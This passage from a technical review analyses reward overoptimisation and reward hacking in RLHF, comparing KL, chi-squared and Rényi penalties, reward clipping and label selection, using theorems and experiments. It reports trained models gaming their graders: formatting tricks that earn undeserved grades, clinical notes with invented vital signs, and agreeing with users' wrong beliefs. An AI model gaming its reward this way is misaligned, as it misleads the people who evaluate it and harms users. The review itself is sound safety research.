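The stricter limits remove about a tenth of the ordinary improvement and nearly all of the policy's ability to make a rare output common. This stops the exploits, but it also stops a policy from learning to give a brilliant answer that the base policy almost never produces. These penalties therefore suit a base policy that is already capable and needs only moderate adjustment.

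A chi-squared penalty grows quickly with the length of the text. If a policy changes the probabilities of 1,000 successive tokens independently, and each change has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the chi-squared divergence for the whole text is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. The KL divergence of the same policy is about 5 nats.

### The best policy under a Rényi limit

Zhang and colleagues derived the policy that maximises the average reward when the Rényi divergence of order a can't exceed a fixed budget. They assume that the reward has a finite moment of order a/(a − 1). If outputs with the highest possible reward have base probability m, and the budget is at least log(1/m), the best policy produces only those outputs. Otherwise it uses the whole budget, and its probabilities are proportional to

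π0(y) · max(U(y) − s, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

for some threshold s. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers. For each output, it maximises (U − s)w − λw^a over non-negative w, where λ is the multiplier for the budget, and setting the derivative to zero gives the power above.

At order 2, an output's weight is proportional to the amount by which its reward exceeds s. At very high orders, the weight is nearly the same for every output with a reward above s, so the policy approaches a quantilizer. Extreme rewards have limited influence because the weights grow as a power of the reward, whereas under exponential tilting they would grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at s for this limit, but the truncation removes outputs with low rewards.

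With the 1/x³ reward, this policy is very different from the exploits of Theorem 1. A gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least about 665, with s = 5.5. The best policy then never produces an output that scores below 5.5, although 99.4% of the base policy's outputs do. Its KL divergence is 5.8 nats, so anyone comparing outputs would notice the change.

They also proved an upper bound on the gain, for tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ), where C sets the scale of the reward. Formally, exp((|U − E_π0[U]|/C)^θ) must have an average of at most 2 under the base policy. For every policy, the gain in average reward is then at most

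C·( (2·(D_a + K))^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where K depends only on a and θ. The proof replaces the exponential moments of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which are infinite for θ below 1, with a divergence based on w·(log(w + A))^(1/θ) for a suitable constant A. It then bounds that divergence by a Rényi divergence.

This bound grows with the divergence D at the right rate, about D^(1/θ), while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows like e^(D/2). Sampling evenly from the top-scoring fraction e^(−D) of the base policy's outputs has a divergence of D at every order and reaches scores of about D^(1/θ). But this bound has large constants and doesn't shrink to zero with the divergence, so Cauchy–Schwarz is much more useful for small changes. For θ = 1/2 and a = 2, this bound allows a gain of about 335C even for a policy identical to the base policy.

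Zhang and colleagues prove that proxy reward is bounded when the Rényi divergence is fixed. They conclude that a Rényi limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model, but their theorem doesn't cover true utility. As the divergence budget grows, the policy that maximizes proxy reward can still lose all its gains in true utility.

This follows from the form of the best policy, whose weight is zero for scores below s and never falls as the score rises. The policy is therefore a mixture of threshold selections with thresholds of at least s. Under the conditions of Theorem 5, which assumes that error and true utility are independent, average true utility under threshold selection returns to its base value as the threshold rises. Under a Rényi limit, s rises as the budget grows, so average true utility must also return to its base value.

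For example, let V be standard normal and let X be an independent error with the 1/x³ tail. With a chi-squared budget of about 3,800, the best policy has s = 10, an average proxy reward of 30 and an average true utility of 0.21. A policy that samples evenly from all outputs scoring above 3 has a chi-squared divergence of only 9.5 but an average true utility of 1.28. Replacing KL removes the exploits that need little divergence, but the developer still has to choose a budget small enough to avoid overoptimisation.

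### A lower bound on true utility

To guarantee that quality improves, we need an assumption that links the proxy to true utility. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume in *Correlated Proxies* that the two have a positive correlation r across the states and actions the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with lower true utility than the base policy.

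One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained for speed blocks a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was essentially a rescaled copy of the true reward. Other work assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount. The correlation condition lets them differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows, which is where exploits tend to occur.

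The proof of their main theorem is short. Let v and u be the true utility and the proxy reward, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Write u = r·v + e. Under the base policy, the remainder e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). The rest of any rise in u must come from v:

E_π[v] ≥ ( E_π[u] − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r.

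Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising E[U] − λ√χ², with λ equal to the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − r²). If the right-hand side of the inequality is above zero, true utility has risen. The proof doesn't assume independence, and it allows heavy tails as long as both variances are finite.

The largest possible lower bound shrinks as the correlation weakens, even though the formula divides by r. E_π[u] can't exceed √χ², so the lower bound is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9 and 0.27√χ² for r = 0.5.

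Sometimes the bound can't guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a case where some policy improves both proxy and true utility, but no policy makes the lower bound positive. When r is below 1/2, most of the proxy's variation in their construction comes from the starting state, which the policy can't choose. A similar problem could arise with language models. If easy prompts get both higher scores and better answers, a sample pooled across prompts will show a strong correlation even if the reward model can't rank two answers to the same prompt.

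The guarantee also covers only fairly small changes to the policy. Suppose the proxy reward is normal under the base policy and r = 0.9. The theorem can then guarantee an improvement of at most 0.72 standard deviations of true utility, reached at a chi-squared divergence of about 3.8. If proxy and true utility are jointly normal, the same policy actually gains 1.35 standard deviations.

Under these assumptions, no policy with a chi-squared divergence above about 28 can have a guaranteed improvement. A chi-squared divergence of 28 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.4 nats, and Ziegler and colleagues trained to targets of 6 and 10 nats. At 10 nats, the proxy reward would have to rise by at least 65 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

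For agents that act over many steps, the theorem uses the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. RLHF normally compares the policies' choices in the states that the new policy reaches, but small differences in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its choices but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

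Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can give a comparable lower bound. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, the divergence between the policies' choices is the same as the occupancy divergence. For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues' method has to estimate the occupancy divergence by training another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

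### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extended this approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find which of these would be worst for a given policy, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

In the standardised units, every such reward has the form v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·z, where z has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with u. The policy's change w − 1 also splits into a part proportional to u, of size E_π[u], and a remainder of size √(χ² − E_π[u]²). The worst possible z points exactly against the remainder, so

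E_π[v] ≥ r·E_π[u] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[u]²).

For any policy, some true reward makes the two sides of the bound equal, so no better bound is possible from r, χ² and the proxy gain alone. The table compares the guarantees, in standard deviations, for r = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 4.

| Gain in proxy reward | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.39 |
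| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.80 |

The earlier guarantee already holds for every true reward with correlation r, although Liu and colleagues describe it as weak against an adversarially chosen reward. The new bound guarantees larger improvements, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policy, because both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, here 0.87. With normal proxy rewards and r = 0.9, the largest improvement the new bound can guarantee is 0.81 standard deviations, up from 0.72.

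The developer still has to choose r, which Liu and colleagues treat as a setting where lower values give more caution. If the base policy never takes some action, the correlation doesn't constrain that action's value, so the worst-case reward for it can be arbitrarily bad.

They also study a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This rules out many implausible worst cases and lets a developer see from the weights which features would cause the most trouble.

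### Errors from too little data

A chi-squared penalty can also help when rewards are bounded, so that no tail is heavy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that arise because a reward model has seen few or no examples of some outputs. The paper assumes that human preferences follow the usual formula based on differences in reward, and that the set of candidate policies includes the best one under its penalty.

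If the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average absolute error on the new policy's outputs to ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. This divergence therefore measures how well accuracy on the training data carries over to the new policy. If only the mean squared error is known, a small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

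Their penalty combines chi-squared divergence with KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy makes no output more than about 1 + R/β times as probable as it was before training. With KL alone, the factor can reach about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The KL part lets them train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They change one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), replacing log w with w + log w.

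Adding specific numbers to their example shows why the difference matters. The base policy gives response A half the time, B and C each once in 2,000 times, and D the rest of the time. A has a true utility of 0.5, B of 1, and C and D of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a one in seven chance that neither B nor C appears. There is then no data to show which of the two is good, so the fitted reward may swap them.

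If it does, then at β = 0.05 the best policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless response C 96% of the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty gives C 0.5% of the time and A nearly always. Raising β to 0.2 reduces the KL policy's use of C to 1%, but that policy then gives D 7% of the time because the penalty holds it too close to the base policy.

Huang and colleagues proved that their method can nearly match any policy that the data cover well. With a suitable β, its shortfall in true utility is roughly proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and χ² is that policy's divergence from the base policy. They give up any guarantee of matching a policy that relies on rare outputs. In the example, the method chooses A because the data contain no evidence that B is better.

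Their result covers errors that more comparisons would remove, but not mistakes that labellers share, because it assumes the true reward is whatever explains the labellers' choices. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so the bound is weak for a reward with extreme values.

### Limiting the reward itself

A developer can instead keep the KL penalty and bound the reward. If scores lie in a range of width b, the square-root law limits the gain in average reward to b√(KL/2), whatever the original tail. Clipping the 1/x³ reward at 10 leaves a range of 9, so at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats the average clipped reward can rise by at most 0.11. A developer can impose the limit after the reward model has produced its score, even if the model's own scores are unbounded, and Mroueh considers bounded rewards an unrealistic assumption for most reward models.

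Clipping also changes the best policy when β is very small. Every output above the limit now has the same score, so the best policy approaches sampling evenly from all of them, which is threshold selection with the clipping limit as the threshold. In the earlier example with a standard normal V and an independent 1/x³ error, average true utility approaches 1.28 with a limit of 3, but only 0.03 with a limit of 100.

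A well-chosen limit can therefore preserve most of the benefit. If the limit is loose, it still removes the exploit of Theorem 1, but the policy ends up not much better than the base policy. To choose the limit well, a developer needs trusted evaluations that show where higher scores stop reflecting higher quality.

The drawback of clipping is that improvements above the limit add no reward. If the reward equaled true utility and were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a limit of 3 would hold the best policy's average true utility to about 3.28 as β goes to zero. Without clipping, that average would grow without bound.

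Smooth transformations keep more of the ordering. Applying the sigmoid to each score bounds the reward but still ranks every output as before. A logarithm leaves the reward unbounded but turns the 1/x³ tail into a light, exponential one. The penalised objective then has a best policy only when β is above 1/3, so a logarithm gives less protection than a bound.

All these transformations change which average the policy maximises. Kwa and colleagues warn that this change can itself misspecify the reward, as with their share-trading agent.

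For example, suppose one strategy earns 2 every day, while another earns 3 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. Their average daily profits are 2 and about −2. If the developer clips daily profit to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn about 2.99 a day, so the agent prefers it.

Clipping discards less information when the scores are learned from human comparisons, because those comparisons contain almost no evidence about the size of extreme scores. A reward model trained this way assigns a 99.995% chance that labellers will prefer an output with a 10-point lead, and practically 100% with a 1,000-point lead. Distinguishing the two would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

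The limit has to apply to the total reward. To show that changing the reward need not cause harm, Kwa and colleagues cite research on Atari games, where developers clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping each step doesn't bound the total over a long task. It wouldn't affect an agent that earns one point every time it repeats an action.

In the earlier example of such an agent, the base policy had a probability of 1/(n + 1) of making at least n repeats. Without a limit on the number of steps, the total reward has an infinite mean even before training. No penalty on probability ratios can then keep the mean finite, so the developer has to limit the total reward or the length of the task.

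## Training experiments on KL and other penalties

Many training experiments have produced overoptimisation, but few have involved heavy-tailed rewards. In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues artificially made a reward heavy-tailed. Gold reward, the score of a stronger evaluator, collapsed under a KL penalty but not under Rényi penalties. Their design doesn't show whether the type of penalty or just its strength made the difference. Most other comparisons concern reward hacking in general. When a learned model supplies the reward, a tuned KL penalty usually beats no penalty, and other methods often beat KL.

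### Overoptimisation with a synthetic gold reward

Human labels are too expensive for measuring true utility throughout many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true utility. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised a language model against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n.

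Gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base policy. Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method:

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times. Beyond those points, the formulas predict a policy worse than the base policy. Errors that are independent of quality can't make best-of-n worse than the base policy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

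Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so a limit of 10 nats allows less optimisation with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

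Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy reward at a given divergence went up, but the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably change, whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping the run earlier would have done. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

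Gao and colleagues didn't measure the tails of their rewards, but their proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, as the square-root law allows for a reward with normal tails. A policy exploiting a heavy tail could gain far more reward per nat of KL. The runs therefore show no sign of the exploits in Theorem 1, although training might have failed to find them. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data.

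### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs with methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well, so the results give little reason to prefer the logarithmic formula.

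Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic rules fit that proxy about equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better.

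Their theory explains why the returns diminish. Suppose each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The best the policy can do is pick the best of about 2pM known responses, so

gain in gold reward ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

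The first term in the minimum is the square-root law, and the second is a limit from the data. With as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected, and if every response were suitable for every prompt, the data limit would become the smaller term at 11.8 nats, and further divergence could not raise the ceiling. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about other responses, which is too strict because reward models generalise from one text to another. It also assumes normal rewards. Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with best-of-n and with exponential tilting over 8,192 sampled responses, but neither test can reach the extremely rare outputs on which Theorem 1 depends.

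### Making the reward heavy-tailed

Zhang and colleagues did vary the tail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on chat data, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps against a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward on 128 held-out prompts.

To vary the tail, they rescaled the proxy's scores to a common mean and spread, then raised the size of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. A score of 3 becomes 6,561 at power 8, while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the outputs doesn't change. If the original scores are normal, any power above 2 gives a heavy tail.

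For each power, Zhang and colleagues trained with Rényi penalties of order 1 to 10, where order 1 is KL, and kept the penalty coefficient β at 1. With KL and a power of 6 or more, the proxy reward generally kept rising while gold reward rose and then collapsed. With orders 2 to 10, gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. They conclude that higher orders limit the policy more reliably when rewards are heavy-tailed. They suggest that rare, extreme rewards dominated the training updates and that the KL penalty on the resulting policy changes was too weak.

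This result fits the theory, but the comparison is unfair because the penalties have equal coefficients. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. The table shows how much stronger for two kinds of change.

| Change from the base policy | KL (nats) | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal distribution shifts by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
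| An exploit goes from one in a billion outputs to one in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

The second row shows the effect that the theory predicts, a penalty that targets rare exploits. But the first row shows that order 10 also penalises an ordinary, broad change ten times as heavily as KL. A stronger KL penalty might therefore have prevented the collapse too. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, and gold reward also levels off when a policy has nearly stopped changing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to tune β for each order and compare the best results.

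Another problem is that the power transform changes the scale of the reward as well as its tail. If the original scores are normal with standard deviation 1, the transformed scores have a standard deviation of about 100 at power 6, 1,400 at power 8 and 26,000 at power 10. A penalty with β = 1 is small compared with rewards of that size. For example, about one base output in 31,600 has an original score above 4, which becomes more than 65,000 at power 8. A policy that samples only from those outputs has a divergence of 10.4 nats at every order, KL included, so its penalty is about 10 points.

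So the objective they wrote down has no maximum under any of these penalties when the reward is heavy-tailed. Their theorem limits the reward when the Rényi divergence has a fixed budget, but they trained with a fixed β instead. A Rényi penalty with a fixed β doesn't prevent a policy from gaining an enormous reward through a moderate divergence.

GRPO complicates the picture further, because its standard form removes the extreme scale when it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. With the four completions that Zhang and colleagues sampled per prompt, no advantage could then exceed 1.73. If they used this form, their explanation that extreme rewards dominated the updates is doubtful, but the transform would still have distorted training. Here is what happens to one group of four:

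| Original score | Advantage at power 1 | Advantage at power 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | −0.57 |
| 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| −0.5 | −1.35 | −0.58 |

At power 8, training discourages the second-best completion almost as much as the worst. The policy therefore loses most of the information about which completions are better, which could harm gold reward even though no score in the group is extreme. A useful control would be to multiply the original scores by 1,400, keeping the shape of their distribution the same. If gold reward collapsed under KL in that run too, the cause would be scale rather than the tail.

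Zhang and colleagues also created heavy tails by adding noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the reward. Gold reward was stable in all these runs, but they list only orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every text, so it doesn't create the exploits described in Theorem 1 under any penalty.

A smaller weakness is that their numerical check of the power transform reports the average of exp(−0.4·U), which depends mostly on very negative rewards, while catastrophic Goodhart depends on very positive ones. The transform stretches both tails equally, so the upper tail was probably heavy too. They report a similar advantage for Rényi penalties in an adversarial experiment, but the KL penalty there did not measure how far the text, as the reward model received it, was from sensible text.

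These experiments are therefore weak evidence that Rényi penalties help against heavy tails in particular. On an artificial reward, one setting of a Rényi penalty prevented a collapse that occurred with one setting of a KL penalty.

### KL against chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning each penalty separately. They trained policies in RLHF and three simulated control tasks, with five random seeds for each setting, and reported the median true utility at the best coefficient. In RLHF, a large reward model stood in for true utility and a smaller one was the proxy. In the control tasks, the proxies were average traffic speed, a pandemic score that left out political costs, and a diabetes score that prioritized saving money on insulin.

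The control-task experiments tested penalties on the policies' choices and penalties on their occupancy measures, which also reflect how often each policy reaches each situation. The RLHF column has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent in RLHF. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | RLHF |
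|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True utility as reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

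Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the base policy. In RLHF, the KL and chi-squared penalties both prevented this and improved on the base policy, by 0.44 points with KL and 0.57 with chi-squared. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds with KL, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared.

In the control tasks, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. In the diabetes task, neither KL nor chi-squared improved on the base policy when the penalty compared choices. When it compared occupancy, KL closed 81% of the gap between the base policy and training on true utility, and chi-squared closed 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties that compared only the situations reached. With these, KL did better than chi-squared on the traffic and pandemic tasks, though KL's traffic results varied enormously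 between seeds.

The chi-squared penalty also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients. This could matter more in practice than its small advantage at the best setting, since a developer can't measure true utility well enough to find that setting reliably. But none of these experiments measured or varied the tail of the reward, so they support chi-squared penalties only against reward hacking in general. In the RLHF experiment, a tuned KL penalty worked almost as well.

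Huang and colleagues reached a similar result when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, some with DPO and others with their chi-squared version of it. The two methods performed about equally at a standard setting, but DPO deteriorated much more when the researchers trained for longer or weakened the penalty. This result supports their theory about errors from too little data, but the experiment didn't test heavy-tailed rewards.

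### Moving the reference policy or flattening the reward

In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues tested two alternatives to a fixed KL penalty. The first, reference resets, periodically replaces the reference policy, as some developers already do. The second, gradient regularisation, replaces the KL penalty with one proportional to the squared length of the average reward's gradient with respect to the network's weights. This discourages policies whose average reward would change sharply with a small change in the weights. The idea is that reward hacking often relies on sharp peaks in the proxy, where a slight change to an output alters its score far more than its quality.

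In ideal training, resets would only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the output probabilities by another factor of exp(U/β), so i rounds have the same optimum as one round with coefficient β/i. In practice, resets worked better than lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs as the gradient shrank late in each round.

They first compared resets with a tuned KL penalty on summaries of Reddit posts. The figures show how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

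| Policy | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a great deal in three cases, while the fixed penalty held up in the fourth. On a broader set of instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the fixed KL penalty did better than resets at two of three model sizes:

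| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty does no more than early stopping, though the two teams used different algorithms and compared policies differently. Gradient regularisation performed best at all three model sizes, but when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with other reward models, resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

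They also trained models on school mathematics problems, with another language model grading each answer from 1 to 5. The 1.5B model answered 37.5% of test questions correctly before training. After training, it answered 1.9% correctly without a penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs, the 0.5B model had learned to get undeserved high grades by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The fall in accuracy is worse than catastrophic Goodhart requires, but heavy tails can't explain it because the reward never exceeded 5. When a rule checked the answers instead, the 0.5B model did worse with the KL penalty (44.2% correct) than without it (52.1%).

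Gradient regularisation has no guarantee for heavy tails either. If a policy has a single adjustable weight, which sets the log-odds of an exploit with reward t, and the exploit has probability p, then the average reward from it is pt and the gradient is p(1 − p)t. While p is small the two are nearly equal, so the penalty limits the exploit's contribution. When p reaches 1 the gradient is zero, so a policy that always uses the exploit incurs no penalty. Training that starts from a small p might never reach that policy, but the objective favours it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the method may favour outputs in a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong.

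He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained image generators and applied the KL penalty only to images whose rewards looked least trustworthy, which were those the proxy ranked much higher than two other reward models did. They report that penalising about 10% of the images in each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking, and they also updated the reference policy during training. This method could in principle catch rare exploits with extreme scores, provided the other reward models don't share the error, but they studied reward hacking in general rather than heavy-tailed errors specifically.

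### Correcting the reward before training

A KL penalty can also work better if the developer first corrects the reward where training is likely to exploit it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) proposed envelope sampling, a way to choose which outputs experts should label. Labelling ordinary outputs of the base policy rarely reveals errors on rare outputs, so envelope sampling draws from the policy that training on the uncorrected reward would produce, favouring that policy's less probable outputs. The method aims to cover every policy that training might produce if the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the current one.

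In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a larger model judged how complete they were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes and then trained the smaller model with DPO. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and the final quality scores in place of physicians.

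| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base outputs | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment is closer to the theory. A language model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two answers per question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate exactly the best policy under a KL penalty. The base policy chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. With β = 0.25 in this report's notation, the best policy for the uncorrected judge chose it 37.7% of the time.

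After 256 labels on outputs from the base policy, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With the same number of labels on envelope samples, it was 2.1%. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

These failures resemble catastrophic Goodhart in that the judge overrated outputs that were rare under the base policy. But Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't test heavy-tailed rewards, and in the trivia experiment a modest error was enough to cause the failure. They kept the form and strength of the KL penalty the same whichever outputs they labelled, so the improvement there came entirely from correcting the reward.
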